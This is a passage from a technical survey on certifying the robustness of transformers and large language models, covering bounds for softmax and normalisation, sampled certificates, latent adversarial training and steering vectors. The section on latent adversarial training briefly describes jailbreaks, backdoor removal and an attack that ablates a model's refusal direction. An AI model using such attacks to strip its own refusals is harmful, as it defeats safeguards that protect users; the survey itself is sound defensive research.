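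The improvement was large on small image models with a single block and no layer normalisation. On a classifier of handwritten zeros and ones that splits each image into 16 patches, the share of correctly classified images certified at a pixel change of 0.03 rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits and a change of 0.02, it rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%. No method that knows only the separate score ranges can improve on this softmax bound, so a tighter bound requires tracking how the scores vary together.

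Normalisation is hard to bound because dividing by a small number gives a large result. If a centred value lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and the standard deviation between 0.1 and 1, interval arithmetic allows results up to 12. The architectural limit of $\sqrt{n-1}$ from earlier caps the bounds, but it's very loose for a wide layer.

Many researchers avoid the problem by changing the model. Liu and colleagues' standard models omit the division by the standard deviation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark of two vision transformers, with two and three layers, that use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. The benchmark dates from 2023, and Ladner and colleagues still list it in the 2026 competition. Results on such models don't automatically apply to a standard transformer of the same size.

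### The largest models with sound bounds

The largest transformers in this work with fully proved bounds on the whole model's output are the six-layer classifiers and a ReLU version of TinyBERT that Liu and colleagues verified. TinyBERT is a compressed language encoder with four layers and about 14 million parameters. Most of these parameters are in its word-embedding table, which comes before the perturbation and so doesn't need verifying.

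In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report results for GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019. Their method represents perturbations with polynomials, so it can keep the product of a query and a key exact instead of replacing it with planes. They mostly certify what an attention head does, for example that it always gives the most weight to the same token.

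Earlier researchers had described two heads in the first layer of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 as attending from a repeated word to its first occurrence. When every number in every token's embedding could change by up to 0.0005, one head's main target was provably stable on all 60 test sentences, and the other's on only one. When the numbers could change by up to 0.002, neither head's main target was provably stable on any sentence. These first-layer results are fully proved.

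For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues replace the earlier blocks with a linear approximation and add a remainder to cover its error. They estimate the remainder from samples and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They describe all their results as sound, but the remainder can be too small even with the safety factor, like the padded ranges discussed earlier. They searched for counterexamples in 450 cases and found none, which is encouraging but isn't a proof. They also give a proved remainder, but on a four-layer test model it was at least 75 times larger than the sampled one.

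With the sampled remainder, the method scaled to the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2. It certified 41.1% of cases, taking about 2,700 seconds per sample. Attacks failed in 90.9% of cases, so many of the uncertified cases may be safe.

The position of the cut matters as much as the size of the model. If the perturbation comes after the last block and no normalisation follows, Somani's formula from the previous section gives the exact safe radius for a model of any size. Each extra block in the tail adds products and a softmax, so verifying the last one or two blocks of a large model may be more realistic than verifying all of it, although the width of the residual stream would still be a problem.

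Sound results also exist for much larger models, but for a different problem. *BEAVER* (2025) bounds the probability that a model's response to a fixed prompt violates a requirement, for models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The model's probabilities for each next token are known, so the verifier can add up the probabilities of the responses it has examined and treat the rest as undecided. It doesn't have to relax attention, because neither the prompt nor the activations are perturbed.

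### Certificates for random prompt changes

Sampling needs only ordinary runs of the model, so it works on models too large for bound propagation. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) studies how much any chosen number inside a model changes when harmless details of a prompt, such as its formatting or spelling, change at random. The experiments measure the score of a possible answer in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

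Their simplest certificate covers a fixed list of $m$ prompts. It assumes that a random change adds an independent amount between $-c$ and $c$ to each of the component's $n$ inputs. Let $C$ be the largest average change in the output over the listed prompts. If the component is $\gamma$-Lipschitz, then with probability at least $1-\varphi$ its output changes on every listed prompt by at most

$$C + c\gamma\sqrt{2n\ln\frac{2m}{\varphi}}.$$

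This formula is less useful than it looks, because the Lipschitz condition guarantees a bound that is always smaller than the probabilistic one. No allowed change to the inputs has Euclidean length greater than $c\sqrt n$, so the output can change by at most $c\gamma\sqrt n$.

A second formula needs no Lipschitz constant. If the variance of the change is at most $V$ for every listed prompt, the bound becomes

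$$C + \sqrt{\frac{Vm}{\varphi}}.$$

For 100 prompts and 95% confidence, the second term is about 45 standard deviations. It is this large because we assume so little about the distribution. We also need valid limits for $C$ and $V$, but estimates from samples may be too low.

Zhou and colleagues also use the first term to improve the model. When random changes shift a score by a similar amount on many prompts, Zhou and colleagues subtract a constant from that score to bring the perturbed scores closer to the original ones. This can tighten the certificate without retraining the whole model. Their appendix extends the theory to unbounded changes and to inputs that change together. The latter is more realistic because replacing one word changes its whole embedding.

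These certificates cover only the prompts on the list. A population-level certificate also covers new prompts from the same distribution as the test prompts. Zhou and colleagues set aside 30 of the 200 examples in each task (15%) for this purpose. Under the held-out test described earlier, 30 independent prompts without a failure show only that at least about 90% of prompts are safe, at 95% confidence.

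A guarantee for random changes doesn't cover changes chosen by an adversary. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared random token replacements with replacements at the same positions that they chose by using the model's gradients to estimate which would do the most damage. The chosen replacements disrupted the output more than the random ones in all six models tested, and also disrupted the hidden activations more in GPT-2.

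### Very large activations

Language models have a few activations that are far larger than the rest. Chan and colleagues removed the five most variable coordinates before comparing hidden activations, because such outliers can dominate the comparison. In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues reported individual activations 100,000 times larger than others. These were nearly constant across inputs and tended to occur in a few fixed coordinates, often at the first token.

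Sampling will easily find a large activation that appears on every input. But if each coordinate has one range for all token positions, the verifier has to allow that large value at every position, even if it only occurs at the first. Separate ranges for each position avoid this but need more bookkeeping, and the positions change with the prompt.

An activation that becomes large only on unusual prompts is more dangerous. If this happens on one prompt in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 prompts will miss it about 90% of the time. Normalisation then spreads the error to other coordinates. Suppose a vector has 4,096 numbers of typical size 1, and one rises to 2,000. The standard deviation rises from about 1 to 31, so normalisation shrinks the others by a factor of 31, and the large one becomes almost exactly 64.

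If a verifier uses a sampled range as an intermediate bound and the sample misses such a prompt, the resulting proof can be false. Just after a normalisation layer, we can avoid this by using the architectural limit instead of a sample. For 4,096 numbers this limit is also about 64, so it covers this extreme case. But it allows every coordinate to be that large at once, so it is usually too loose to prove anything.

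### Training against hidden perturbations

Latent adversarial training, mentioned earlier, works in two steps. For each training example, a gradient search looks for a small change $\delta$ to the activations that makes the model behave as badly as possible. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the harm:

$$\min_{\text{weights}}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \text{loss}\big(t(h(x)+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

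Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this method in 2024 on image classifiers, text classifiers and text generators. Compared with perturbing the inputs, it usually improved both resistance to new kinds of attack and performance on ordinary data. Later that year, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues trained language models against perturbations that pushed them towards a specific harmful behaviour. This training made the models harder to jailbreak and used far less computation than a strong earlier method. It also removed backdoors without requiring knowledge of their triggers.

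These results show that particular attacks became less successful. They don't certify robustness, because the inner search finds only some harmful perturbations, and the trained model may still fail on others of the same size. In 2025, for example, Alexandra Abbas and colleagues attacked models by removing the direction in activation space that corresponds to refusing a request. They found that latent adversarial training made a model more resistant to directions computed from other models, but more vulnerable to a direction computed from its own activations.

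The smallest successful attack gives an upper limit on the safe radius, and a certificate gives a lower limit. For large language models, we usually have only the upper limit.

### Steering vectors and realistic radii

A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make it translate or refuse. There seems to be no published certified bound on how a steering vector changes the output of a full language model, though two results come close.

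*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) writes the final residual stream as

$$h + \alpha v + R(\alpha),$$

where $h$ is the activation before steering, $v$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ is its strength and $R(\alpha)$ is everything that later blocks add. Every component of $R(\alpha)$ stays below a fixed limit, because each block normalises its input. At very large strengths, $\alpha v$ therefore dominates, and after the final normalisation the output hardly depends on the prompt. At ordinary strengths, $R(\alpha)$ can be as large as $\alpha v$, so the limit doesn't tell us what the model will do.

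*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) bounds how much steering and adding a token to the prompt can differ in their effects on the output of one attention step. The bound is small when the current query is close, in two relevant directions, to the query the steering vector was designed for. The paper doesn't track the difference through the rest of the network.

Measurements show how large the perturbation set would have to be. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, gave two models prompts with worked examples of a task, then shuffled the answers. They measured how far this moved the activation vector at one layer and compared that distance with the length of an effective steering vector.

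| | Qwen, changing verbs to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Median natural change | 2.74 | 0.78 |
| Length of steering vector | 210.80 | 20.22 |
| Effect of full steering | 54% | 82% |
| Effect of steering scaled to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |

Each effect is a percentage of the improvement from copying the correct prompt's activations into all the remaining layers. The steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural changes, and they had almost no effect when scaled down. A ball large enough to contain them would also contain a huge number of activation vectors unlike any the prompts produce.

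The steering vectors in *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) are milder, with 9% to 14% of the residual stream's average length. At the highest strength, 94.2% of the coordinates stayed within three standard deviations of their usual mean, which the paper takes as evidence that the steered activations are still typical. But a box requires every coordinate to stay in range. In a residual stream with 3,584 coordinates, the remaining 5.8% would be about 208 coordinates out of range, compared with about 10 for a normal distribution.

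Small changes can also matter if they are in the right direction. Shih and colleagues trained a model to track a changing state and then edited its activations within 16 dimensions, using the average difference between two real states. In two versions of the task, the model continued from the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* that the directions to which a model's behaviour is most sensitive can reverse the intended effect. Removing them from a steering vector shortened it by less than 3% in typical settings but reduced its curvature, a measure of this sensitivity, by a median factor of four.

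Current certificates cover much smaller changes than most of these. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a radius of 0.002 is about 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so a certificate would need a radius about 14 times as large to cover even that substitution.

For a known steering vector, a ball is unnecessary. If its strength can vary from 0 to $\alpha_{\max}$, the perturbation set is just the line segment from $h$ to $h + \alpha_{\max}v$. Backward propagation to the steered layer then gives

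$$t(h+\alpha v) \;\ge\; \Lambda h + d + \min(0,\ \alpha_{\max}\Lambda v).$$

A verifier could split the segment into short pieces and bound each one separately. Halving the ranges of two factors reduces the average gap in their product to a quarter, and the number of pieces wouldn't grow with the width of the residual stream. This kind of proof might work on larger models than a proof over a ball would, but it would cover only one prompt and one next token. In practice, people often add the vector at every token of a long response.
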